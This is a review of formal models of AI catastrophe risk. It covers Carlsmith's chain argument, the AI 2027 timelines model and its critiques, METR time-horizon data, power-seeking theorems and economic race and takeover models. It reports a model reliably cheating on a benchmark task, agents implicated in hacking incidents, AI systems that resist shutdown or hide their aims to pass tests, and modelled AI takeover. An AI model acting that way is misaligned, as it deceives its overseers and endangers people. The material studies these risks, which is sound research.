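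This second complaint is about the person giving the estimates, but TD_Pilditch also objects to the chain itself, writing that it implies a single path of causes and effects. A product of properly conditioned probabilities doesn't require a single path. In his example, he first supposes that AGI is feasible with probability 0.3 and that somebody builds it in 80% of those cases, which gives a 24% chance that it is built. He then adds a 60% chance that people have an incentive to build it, with a 90% chance of success if they do and 5% if they don't, and the answer falls to about 17%. He attributes the difference to the missing variable. But the new numbers imply a 56% chance that somebody builds AGI if it is feasible, not 80%, so the answers differ because the two calculations use different estimates for the same step. Breaking a step into parts is useful because it exposes such inconsistencies,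 and it can raise or lower the answer.

The complaint about missing routes is harder to answer. Carlsmith agreed that catastrophe could come without all six steps. A developer might deploy a system by accident or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive, and a system that doesn't qualify as APS might still seek power. He therefore described the product of his six estimates as a lower bound, even for power-seeking AI before 2070. But it is a lower bound only if those estimates are right. If he was too pessimistic about the third step, for example, the true probability could be lower than his product even with the extra routes included.

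Carlsmith argued in his defence that a short argument can hide the same steps. Somebody who directly assigns a 30% probability to catastrophe has still assumed that developers will build the systems, fail to align them and fail to contain them. He added versions of his argument with fewer premises and versions about things going well, but doubted that they removed much of the bias, because he was already used to the original six premises.

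A survival story, meaning an account of how humanity avoids catastrophe, also has steps. Someone who expects developers to solve alignment, competitors to adopt the solution and governments to stop everybody else has to multiply the probabilities of those steps. *A Model-based Approach* links this way of counting to the researcher Nate Soares, who thinks many things must go right to avoid disaster, and to Michael Cohen, who makes survival depend on solving six open technical problems. If six events each have a conditional probability of 80%, the risk of catastrophe is 26% when catastrophe requires all six and 74% when survival does.

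But humanity may have more than one survival story. AI progress might stall, say with probability 0.3, or governments might ban the dangerous systems, say with probability 0.1. Catastrophe then requires every story to fail. If they are independent, the risk is 0.74 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 46%. *A Model-based Approach* argues that humanity got past earlier threats without first securing complete safety, so a list of conditions that must all be met may be too demanding. The difficulty of imagining earlier steps also applies to survival. If developers do solve alignment, the world is probably a competent one, which makes the later steps of survival more likely too.

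Rewording alone cannot settle this, because negating Carlsmith's premises and subtracting each probability from one gives the same total. The disagreement is about which conditions are necessary and which are sufficient, as with the "AND/OR?" gates in ASI-PATH. If any one of many developers could cause the catastrophe alone, the model needs an OR gate across developers, and a single chain will understate the risk. If any of several institutions could stop the process, the catastrophe requires all of them to fail, so the model needs an AND gate across them and will overstate the risk if it omits some.

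The field has tended to skip these questions. A recurring complaint is that people working on AI risk have refined parameters, through surveys, forecasting questions and studies of computing power, but neglected structure. TD_Pilditch counted more than 400 posts on AI risk on one forum and thought that people were collecting arguments faster than they were combining them. The 2023 MTAIR model partly supports the complaint. It came with a long discussion of alternative structures, but most of what it added to Carlsmith's calculation concerned how uncertain the six numbers are and how much weight to give them.

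A chain of steps leaves out the race between the catastrophe and its prevention, and estimating the steps more carefully does not fix this. Suppose a chain gives a 9% risk of catastrophe. If the catastrophe comes, it is equally likely to come in 2040, 2050 or 2060. Researchers will find a complete solution to alignment in 2045, 2055 or 2065, also with equal probability and independently. A modeller who compares only the middle dates would conclude that the solution comes five years too late and leave the risk at 9%. But in three of the nine possible pairs of dates, the solution comes first and prevents the catastrophe, so the risk is 6%.

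More structure also has drawbacks. The race model requires two sets of dates that nobody knows, and it treats alignment as a problem that researchers solve once and completely. A chain may be good enough to answer the question in Carlsmith's title, which requires only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it is much less suitable for a government that wants to know what a five-year delay would achieve.

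### What fills the steps that depend on people

Modellers lose much of the detail in the political steps when they turn them into inputs. Carlsmith described how a serious accident might lead to recalls, new laws, international agreements and changes in the market, and how competition or very rapid progress might defeat all of these. In the calculation, this account is only part of what determines two probabilities, 65% for the fourth step and 40% for the fifth.

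| Model | Nodes that turn largely on human decisions | What fills them |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | Whether anyone builds a seed AI; whether developers attempt safe goals or containment; the five interventions | True-or-false values, with the interventions left to the user |
| Carlsmith | Deployment and reactions in steps 4 and 5; part of steps 2 and 3 | His own subjective probabilities |
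| *A Model-based Approach* | The same decisions, with an inadequate human response named as a condition | The user's sliders or the reviewers' estimates |
| TD_Pilditch | Incentive to build and deploy; the build itself; how well people understand the AI and its surroundings | Probability tables, partly from earlier analyses and partly his own placeholders |

Carlsmith documents these inputs best, giving a reason for nearly every number. TD_Pilditch colour-coded his conditional probabilities by how well they were supported: green for those that follow from logic, yellow for those that draw on earlier analyses, and orange for new guesses that experts had not examined.

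His table for incentives comes closest to a model of behaviour, because it shows how people's willingness to deploy an AI changes with what they know about it. But it describes a single implementer who sees the danger and holds back. A developer who expects a rival to go ahead anyway may reason differently. TD_Pilditch knew this, and cited prisoner's dilemmas, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off, as one reason somebody might build AGI even without a general incentive. He set the probability of that at 50%, so the model represents all competition between developers with a single placeholder.

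## Modelling the technical steps

In defending mixed models, Martin assumed that the technical steps can be modelled explicitly. Several explicit models exist for capability, meaning what AI systems can do and when. For misalignment, there are theorems and test results, which are much harder to turn into a probability.

Outsiders have examined the capability model behind AI 2027 more closely than any other. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027 in April 2025. In that scenario, a company builds a superhuman coder in March 2027 and uses it to speed up AI research. Superintelligence follows, and whether it kills everyone depends on what governments decide. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) models only the arrival of the superhuman coder. With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many copies of this system as it has human research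 engineers, and each copy would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The simulations exclude the political steps by assuming that neither governments nor companies deliberately slow progress. They also assume that no disaster interferes.

### Extending the trend in task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives people and AI systems the same software tasks and records how long the people take. A system has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take skilled people an hour. In METR's data, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. From 2024 on, it doubled every three and a half months, though that figure is based on few data points.

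The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods extends this trend until it reaches the horizon a superhuman coder would need. It starts at 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, with a central doubling time of 4.5 months. If the doubling time T stays constant and H₀ is the starting horizon, the horizon after t months is:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

Lifland's central guess was that a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of ten working years (20,000 hours) on tasks like METR's. Reaching that horizon would take 16.3 more doublings, or 73 months.

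The method also allows for a curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The idea is that long tasks mostly demand planning and correcting mistakes, so a system that can handle a one-month project may need little extra skill for a two-month one. If r is the ratio of each doubling time to the last, here 0.9, then n doublings take:

T + Tr + Tr² + … + Trⁿ⁻¹ = T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

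The total time for any number of doublings never exceeds T / (1 − r), which is 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon after t months is H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58). At month 45, the term in brackets reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite.

| Doublings | Horizon | Months needed at a constant 4.5 each | Months needed if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 hours | 27 | 21 |
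| 13 | 1 working year | 59 | 34 |
| 20 | 130 working years | 90 | 40 |
| 30 | 134,000 working years | 135 | 43 |
| Unlimited | Infinite | Never | 45 |

Month 45, counting from March 2025, is December 2028. Lifland gave this "superexponential" curve a 45% probability, constant doubling 45%, and a slowing trend 10%. Jurkovic gave them 40%, 50% and 10% respectively.

The simulation then assumes that AI speeds up AI research, whichever curve a run uses. In Lifland's central estimate, algorithms at first improve about 1.1 times as fast as they would without AI help, and 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder exists. The simulation also adds about four months for making the system cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models than they release. Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder was August 2027, and Jurkovic's was also in 2027.

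The required horizon is the input with the least data behind it. Jurkovic put it at a month and a half and Lifland at ten years, a gap of more than six doublings. At a constant doubling time, that gap alone shifts the forecast by 28 months. Lifland's own 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the other method. It first estimates when AI systems will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that a program can score automatically. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores gave a date of 2026. The forecasters then listed what such a system would still lack and estimated how long each gap would take to close, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a separate set of estimates.

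| Gap still to close | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without supplied feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to frontier AI work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

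To his credit, Lifland explained how he arrived at the third row, which is the product of three guesses. He guessed that removing intermediate feedback adds 1 to 18 months, multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real work gives even less feedback, and then multiplied by 10% to 50% because the earlier gaps would already include part of this time. He asked the AI model o3-mini to combine the ranges, got 0.8 to 45 months, and kept the answer because it seemed roughly right.

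With this method, the median was December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. The difference of about five years comes from the inputs, not the method. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch endorsed the method as clever and said it much preferred forecasts from a model to forecasts from "vibes".

A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* also objected to the structure, arguing that people have poor intuitions about what a task requires, so every time AI systems close the listed gaps, somebody discovers new ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from what superhuman coding needs, with the concession that researchers once thought chess would require general intelligence. The row for "anything else" is meant to cover undiscovered gaps, but nobody can estimate its size from data.

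### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model after reading its code. He thought the forecasters had given hardly any reason for their accelerating curve, to which they assigned at least 40% of the probability. He fitted another accelerating curve to METR's data that had the same number of parameters and matched the past equally well. His curve predicted a horizon of a few months in 2030, while the forecasters' type of curve had already gone to infinity by then.

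He also pointed out that the date when the formula makes the horizon infinite doesn't depend on the starting horizon. Suppose AI systems could only do tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds. They would start 36 doublings further back, but under the formula they would reach a horizon of ten working years in month 45 instead of month 37.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), the forecasters argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the systems already are. Under that rule, a system with a 15-nanosecond horizon would have a doubling time of 16 years and would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. The curve is then no longer absurd, but the published simulation did not enforce this link between the two inputs, so a user who changed only one of them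 got nonsense.

titotal then ran the model backwards to see whether it reproduced the past, and it did so badly. Part of the cause was a bug. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code made algorithms improve 3.06 times as fast as without AI, the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5. Lifland had meant to average only the excess over 1, which gives 1.87. In the years before 2025 the faulty version even produced values below 1, as if AI had been slowing research down. With the bug fixed, the accelerating curve fits the past much better and the constant one worse. The forecasters admitted that the good fit was largely luck, since they had not run this check before publishing.

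They also conceded that the simulation did not use the RE-Bench curve directly, only dates that each forecaster had chosen after looking at it, and that this part of the model had little purpose. They agreed that a graph they had circulated widely did not come from the model, and that the code for the graph had a separate bug. They paid titotal $500.

The corrections to the simpler method, some prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Fixing the bug accounts for nine months of the shift in the median. A change Lifland had already made in May 2025, to allow properly for diminishing returns to research, had added thirteen months.

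They defended the curve itself and said they should have given it more than 45%. A system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by METR's definition, so if anyone builds one, the horizon must reach infinity at a finite level of capability. The argument is sound if one accepts its premises, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. Their next model used a central figure of 8% per doubling instead of 10%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and everything else unchanged, the horizon would then reach infinity in month 56 instead of month 45. With the 15% they had stated for the circulated graph, it would do so in month 30.

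### The "least bad" defence

Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo also defended publishing the model, calling it the "least bad" one available and challenging critics to produce a better one. Lifland argued, much as Epstein did about implicit models, that somebody deciding whether to start law school either guesses when AI will transform legal work or tacitly assumes that it is far off. The essay *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* made a similar argument. It praised titotal's technical findings but considered him overconfident about the philosophical conclusions he drew from them.

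One alternative was to extend METR's seven-month trend, which puts Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's around the end of 2034. This needs far fewer guesses, but it leaves out any speed-up from AI, which most people in the dispute expect to matter. A sensible user would have looked at the model, this extrapolation and several other curves, without giving any one of them much weight. Being the best available is also a weak recommendation for a model if readers trust it more than its inputs deserve. The forecasters seem to have partly accepted this, because in December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

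### Whether the episode vindicated Cowen

In *Modeling errors in AI doom circles*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen quoted titotal's list of errors. He wrote that he had been saying for years that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling", and that the episode vindicated him.

He has a good case for formal modelling. titotal could find faults such as the interpolation bug because there were equations and code to read, which an essay would not have provided. But this also counts against his 2023 complaint, since the people he was criticising have now built a formal model of one step. That model forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, and moving the date from 2027 to 2029 leaves open how likely a catastrophe is after that.

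People disagreed most about peer review. One reply was that the critique served as the review, because a qualified stranger had checked the work in public and the forecasters had paid him and corrected it, which traditional journals seldom manage so quickly. But titotal, who wrote the critique, had been happy to ignore the forecast until it reached millions of people. A less famous model would not have had such a reader, and by the time he wrote, most people had already taken in the forecast date. Hundreds of people had commented on drafts without catching the bug. Referees might also have missed it, since they rarely run an author's code, but they would probably have asked how well the curve fitted past data, a check the forecasters had skipped.

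### The forecasts and the measurements in 2026

The AI Futures Project has since replaced the model. The new model's milestone is the automated coder, reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. A later update moved the dates slightly earlier again.

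The group also graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and judged that the measurable quantities had advanced at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The other predictions are harder to grade. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland agreed that the date and the general shape of progress were meant to be reasonable, but that many of the concrete events were individually unlikely.

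The new model, at least in its original form, still used METR's horizons to set how much progress an automated coder requires. But in May 2026 METR warned that its measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and described the capabilities as getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. This failure bears directly on the gap for working without supplied feedback, which Lifland had put at six months.

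ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the existing data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That would move a forecast with a 4.5-month doubling time by about five months, which is small compared with the disagreement over what time horizon to use as the forecast's endpoint.

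*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examines whether each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for the AI barely rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily with each further doubling. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons as systems passed through that range may therefore reflect the use of task length as the unit of measurement. The data show no sign that doublings get easier above half an hour, but Lifland expects them to get easier mainly for tasks of weeks or months, where there are few data.

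There is now some evidence for the speed-up from AI too. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the increase to AI and none of it to faster growth in training compute. If algorithms supply half of all progress, as in the 2025 model, and AI caused only half of the increase, then AI would be making algorithms improve about 1.9 times as fast, close to the 1.87 that Lifland had intended for the halfway point. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this several months ahead of AI 2027's timeline. He also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the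 part that matters most for extrapolation, so outsiders cannot check it.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, based on records of how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds that the length of real research task that OpenAI's systems could handle with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's chart implied. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and real work is messier. Both findings can be true, since AI may speed up research a good deal as an assistant while finishing few long projects alone. The 2025 model linked the speedup in research to the length of project AI can finish alone, but the new data suggest that the two need not rise together.

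### What a power-seeking theorem proves

A modeller of misalignment wants to know how likely a trained system is to try to gain power or avoid shutdown when nobody intended it to. The best-known formal result is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and colleagues, 2021). The paper models an agent in a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy chooses the actions that earn the most reward over time. The paper defines the power of a state, roughly, as how much reward an optimal agent can earn starting from it, averaged over many possible reward functions.

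In a small example of the argument, an agent can either let itself be switched off or keep running and then settle in one of three other final states. Only the final state earns a reward. Four different reward values can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. Being switched off has the highest value in six of them, so the optimal agent keeps running in the other 18. With 99 other final states instead of three, it would keep running in 99% of the assignments.

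The theorems generalise this counting. Suppose that, after relabelling the states, one action leaves open at least a copy of every option the other does. Then, for any reward function, the first action is optimal for at least half of that function's relabelled versions. The proof does not assume hostility or a survival instinct.

The theorem assumes that the agent is optimal, that the world is finite and fully visible to it, and that the options have the required symmetry. Above all, it counts reward functions without weighting them by how likely training is to produce them. Developers don't pick one of the 24 orders at random. The theorem holds whether their training succeeds and the agent resists being switched off in, say, 1% of cases, or fails badly and the agent resists in 99%. A trained network also may not maximise any fixed reward, because training uses rewards to adjust the network,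 which doesn't necessarily make the network pursue reward.

Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the unrealistic requirement of optimality and covered a broader class of decision-makers, those whose behaviour can be redirected by changing a parameter. Their result still counts settings of the parameter and doesn't identify which ones training would find. The model also contains no people who could respond, and keeping options open falls far short of disempowering humanity. Carlsmith assigned a 40% probability to alignment being much harder than building attractive but misaligned systems. The theorem is a reason not to treat power-seeking as a rare outcome that requires a strange goal, but no calculation leads from it to 40% or any other figure.

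### What tests can supply

Tests measure how often real systems misbehave. Lifland and Jurkovic left out one RE-Bench task because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it and METR had found no prompt that stopped it. This is misalignment on a very small scale, and it shows that systems don't always do what their developers meant. The Indian Express also mentions several high-profile hacking incidents involving autonomous AI agents in 2026, so harmful behaviour isn't confined to benchmarks. But to turn incidents into a rate, one would also have to count the times similar agents had the opportunity to cause harm and behaved well.

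Tests that find no dangerous actions are harder to interpret. If testers see none in 300 independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. A company that runs a million similar tasks a day could still face up to about 10,000 dangerous actions each day. More trials with no dangerous actions would lower this limit, as long as the system behaves in testing as it will in use.

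A system that hides its aims breaks that condition. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system has a 30% chance of being misaligned, and that an aligned system always passes the tests. If a misaligned system passes only 10% of the time, a pass reduces the chance of misalignment to 4%. If it passes 90% of the time, the chance only falls to 28%. The tests don't reveal which case applies. Researchers can get some idea by training a system to have a hidden aim and asking testers to find it, but they have to assume that aims that arise by accident are about as easy to find.

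The technical steps therefore depend more on judgement than Martin's division suggests. In the capability model, the starting horizon, the past doubling time and now an early estimate of the speed-up from AI come from data. Forecasters choose the finishing line, the future shape of the curve and most of the gaps, and those choices move the date by years. The probability of misalignment is still a judgement, informed by theorems and tests. Capability forecasts do have a practical advantage over guesses about governments, because new measurements arrive every few months and have already led forecasters to move their dates both earlier and later.

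## Modelling actors through their incentives

There are already several models built on the actors' incentives, as the critic of MTAIR wanted. The best known is almost ten years older than Cowen's challenge. In most of them, the modeller looks for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no actor can gain by changing only its own choice.

In some models, the risk of catastrophe depends on how the actors behave. In others, the modeller assumes a probability of extinction, say 1%, and calculates how people should respond to it. A model that assumes the risk can't explain how the world is supposed to end, which is what Cowen asked, though it may be useful for other questions.

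### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

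A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. In equilibrium the two are equal:

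s = µ / (en), or total safety if µ is at least en

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. A larger µ makes it safer, because skimping on safety seldom changes who wins when capabilities differ a lot.

If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best two teams. The runner-up can win only by cutting its safety to s − Δ, where s is the leader's level, and this isn't worth doing if s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e). The leader can therefore keep its safety level as high as Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it, but in a close race that level is very low. In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams take the most risk. The table gives the probability of disaster from the paper's formulas with µ = 2.

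| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. Adding teams can also lower the risk. If µ is 10, enmity is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the best of five is rarely weak.

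In *Racing to the precipice*, published in the journal AI and Society in 2016, the teams' incentives determine how far they cut safety. A safety level of s means a disaster with probability 1 − s by definition, which contains no information about AI, so the 60% is not a forecast. The model also doesn't specify what the disaster is or allow anyone outside the race to intervene. Still, it is a model, so Cowen was wrong to say in 2023 that there wasn't a single one, unless he meant one with data.

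### Rivals who can watch each other

The teams in that race choose only once, whereas the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can change their speed of development at any time. The paper studies when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention, as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had urged in the month it appeared.

A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research or in institutions, rises at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α when it develops at full speed, and shrinks at rate β when its rival does. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by staying exactly on the threshold, where there is no risk.

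In the simplest version, the risk above the threshold is constant, and the result depends on how that risk compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With invented values of 20% a year for α, 10% a year for β and one half for g, the cutoffs are 5% and 10% a year.

If racing carries an annual risk of disaster below 5%, the firms cannot sustain pacing, because they gain more from the extra growth than they expect to lose in a disaster. At 4% a year, they would run a 33% chance of disaster within ten years. Between 5% and 10%, both firms would rather pace, and pacing is an equilibrium. Racing is also an equilibrium, because a firm whose rival races regardless does better by racing too. Above 10%, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. The firms accept high risks because they count only their own lost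 profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about society's losses would pace more readily.

The paper also covers firms that develop better models internally than they have released. If rivals see progress only when a model is deployed, a firm can stop pacing unnoticed and build a lead. With the values above, a discount rate of 12% and a risk of 5.5% a year, pacing holds only if firms can hide their progress for at most about a year and a half. If the risk is 7% a year, pacing holds even if they can hide it for up to six and a half years.

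Transparency therefore makes the race safer in the 2026 model but more dangerous in the 2013 one. Each team in the 2013 model chooses once, so news that a rival is close only makes the leader hurry. The 2026 model lets firms respond to what they see, and the threat of a renewed race deters cheating. AI companies release models several times a year and react to each other's releases, which suggests the 2026 model fits ordinary competition better. A final sprint by a company that expects to win outright might look more like the 2013 model. The mathematics can't determine which situation applies, so anyone writing disclosure rules has to decide which one they are regulating.

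Fudenberg and Koh assume both the disaster rate and the speed at which safety improves. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of a race between the United States and China, also assumes the pace of safety research, which is fixed at a rate neither player can change. Neither model can therefore show directly what a larger safety budget would achieve.

Models of states reach opposite conclusions depending on how bad a catastrophe is assumed to be for the state that causes it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which every state reduces alignment to the minimum. This conclusion follows almost directly from the paper's assumptions that states value relative capability above absolute safety and that alignment slows capability down.

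*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the harm from losing control exceed the value of winning. A front-runner and a laggard each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Both pause out of self-interest if the harm is great enough, and both race if it is small. In between, under some conditions each would pause if it trusted the other to do so, and under others the front-runner pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it. The more the winner gains over the loser, the greater the harm must be for a joint pause to be stable.

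This model derives whether states race, but it assumes that a state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, but they do not calculate it from those answers.

### An AI that chooses

Hudson (2024), in *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk*, responds directly to Cowen's challenge and makes the AI itself an actor. The starting point is a textbook economy in which consumers own various goods, always want more of each, and trade at prices that balance supply and demand. Nobody produces anything. One of the consumers is a superintelligent AI, which chooses k before trading begins. If k = 0, it trades like everyone else. If k = 1, it kills the other consumers and takes what they own. Its budget is:

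value of what the AI consumes = (1 − k) × value of its own goods + k × value of all goods

Hudson proves that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everybody, and that no other equilibrium is better for the AI. This follows because with k = 1 the AI consumes everything in the economy, and no trade can give it more than that. Hudson adds that the AI might be indifferent if it already gets everything it wants. This would require an AI whose wants can be satisfied, and it cannot happen under the stated assumptions, because living people always keep something that the AI would like to have.

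The catastrophe therefore requires an AI that always wants more, places no value on people, can kill everyone without sacrificing anything to do it, and loses nothing useful once they are dead. Hudson expects economists to object that AI won't have the power, since they often think AIs would keep each other in check, as people do. Hudson replies that AIs which each want people dead would probably find a way to cooperate and share the gains.

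A second objection is that developers choose an AI's goals deliberately. Hudson answers that nobody has a complete specification of safe goals, and that AIs with limited goals would lose out to AIs with unlimited ones. A third objection is that today's language models don't maximise anything. Hudson agrees, but expects this to change because companies have strong reasons to build maximisers.

A commenter suggested that people might be worth more to the AI alive because they have a comparative advantage in producing some things. But comparative advantage only shows that trading is better than not trading, whereas the AI in this model compares trading with owning everything. It would gain from keeping people alive only if their future output were worth more to it than all their property, including the land and energy it could use itself.

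The AI's power matters more. Suppose it owns 10 of 100 equal units, values each unit equally, and would lose everything if an attack failed. It would then attack if it expected to succeed more than 10% of the time. Much of the dispute about AI risk is over whether that chance is nearer 1% or 90%, and in Hudson's model it is 100%. The AI's decision to kill follows from its incentives, unlike in the race models, but its power and aims are assumed. Hudson concedes that adding the option to kill "feels almost like cheating", and hopes sceptics will use the model to say which assumption they reject. The model is useful for that, but it gives no probability and nothing in it can be compared with data.

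### How much to spend, and how much risk to accept

Charles Jones, whose growth model Cowen had dismissed as too dependent on one factor, takes the danger as given and asks what preventing it is worth. In Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a representative person divides income y between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk:

maximise u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

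Here u(c) is the benefit of consuming now, V is the value of future life, β is the discount factor, and δ(x) is the probability of extinction. Spending x lowers that probability with diminishing returns, but cannot lower it below a fixed minimum.

In the baseline, the risk without any spending is 1%, realised once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Each life is worth about $10 million, in line with the figures American agencies use for safety rules. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The amount is this large, even without counting future generations, because avoiding a 1% chance of losing $10 million is worth $100,000, more than the average American's share of a year's GDP.

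Jones then ran ten million simulations, drawing the initial risk from between 0% and 2%, the removable share from between 0% and 100%, and the other main inputs from similarly wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In 33% it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. When the initial risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. The effect of spending on risk is probably the hardest input to defend, since nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of extinction.

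Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the risk into parts. AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people arrives with probability p₁, takes over the important decisions with probability p₂, and is misaligned with probability p₃. If it is aligned at first, there is a probability p₄ that it cannot correct its aims when circumstances change. Each probability is conditional on the earlier events, so:

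p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Setting all four values to 0.5 gives 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. Values of 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 give about the same total. The paper lists such combinations beside the totals that well-known people have stated, but Growiec and Prettner chose the values themselves and warn readers not to attribute them to those people.

In the model, the AI's aims determine what it does after a takeover. If it maximises some good that people don't need, it diverts all resources to that good and people die. If its aims cover only part of what people need, it stops supplying the rest, such as fresh water, as soon as it can provide the part it values separately. If its aims include something lethal, it produces that as well. Rapid growth may also have side effects that build up until they kill everyone, or the AI may stop working after people depend on it. These accounts are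 more specific than "the system causes a disaster", but the model doesn't derive how likely the AI is to have such aims.

Growiec and Prettner then ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept for faster growth. In their main case, a takeover raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and the planner should go ahead only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. That limit depends heavily on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If θ were 1 instead of the main case's 1.5, the planner would accept a 45% risk.

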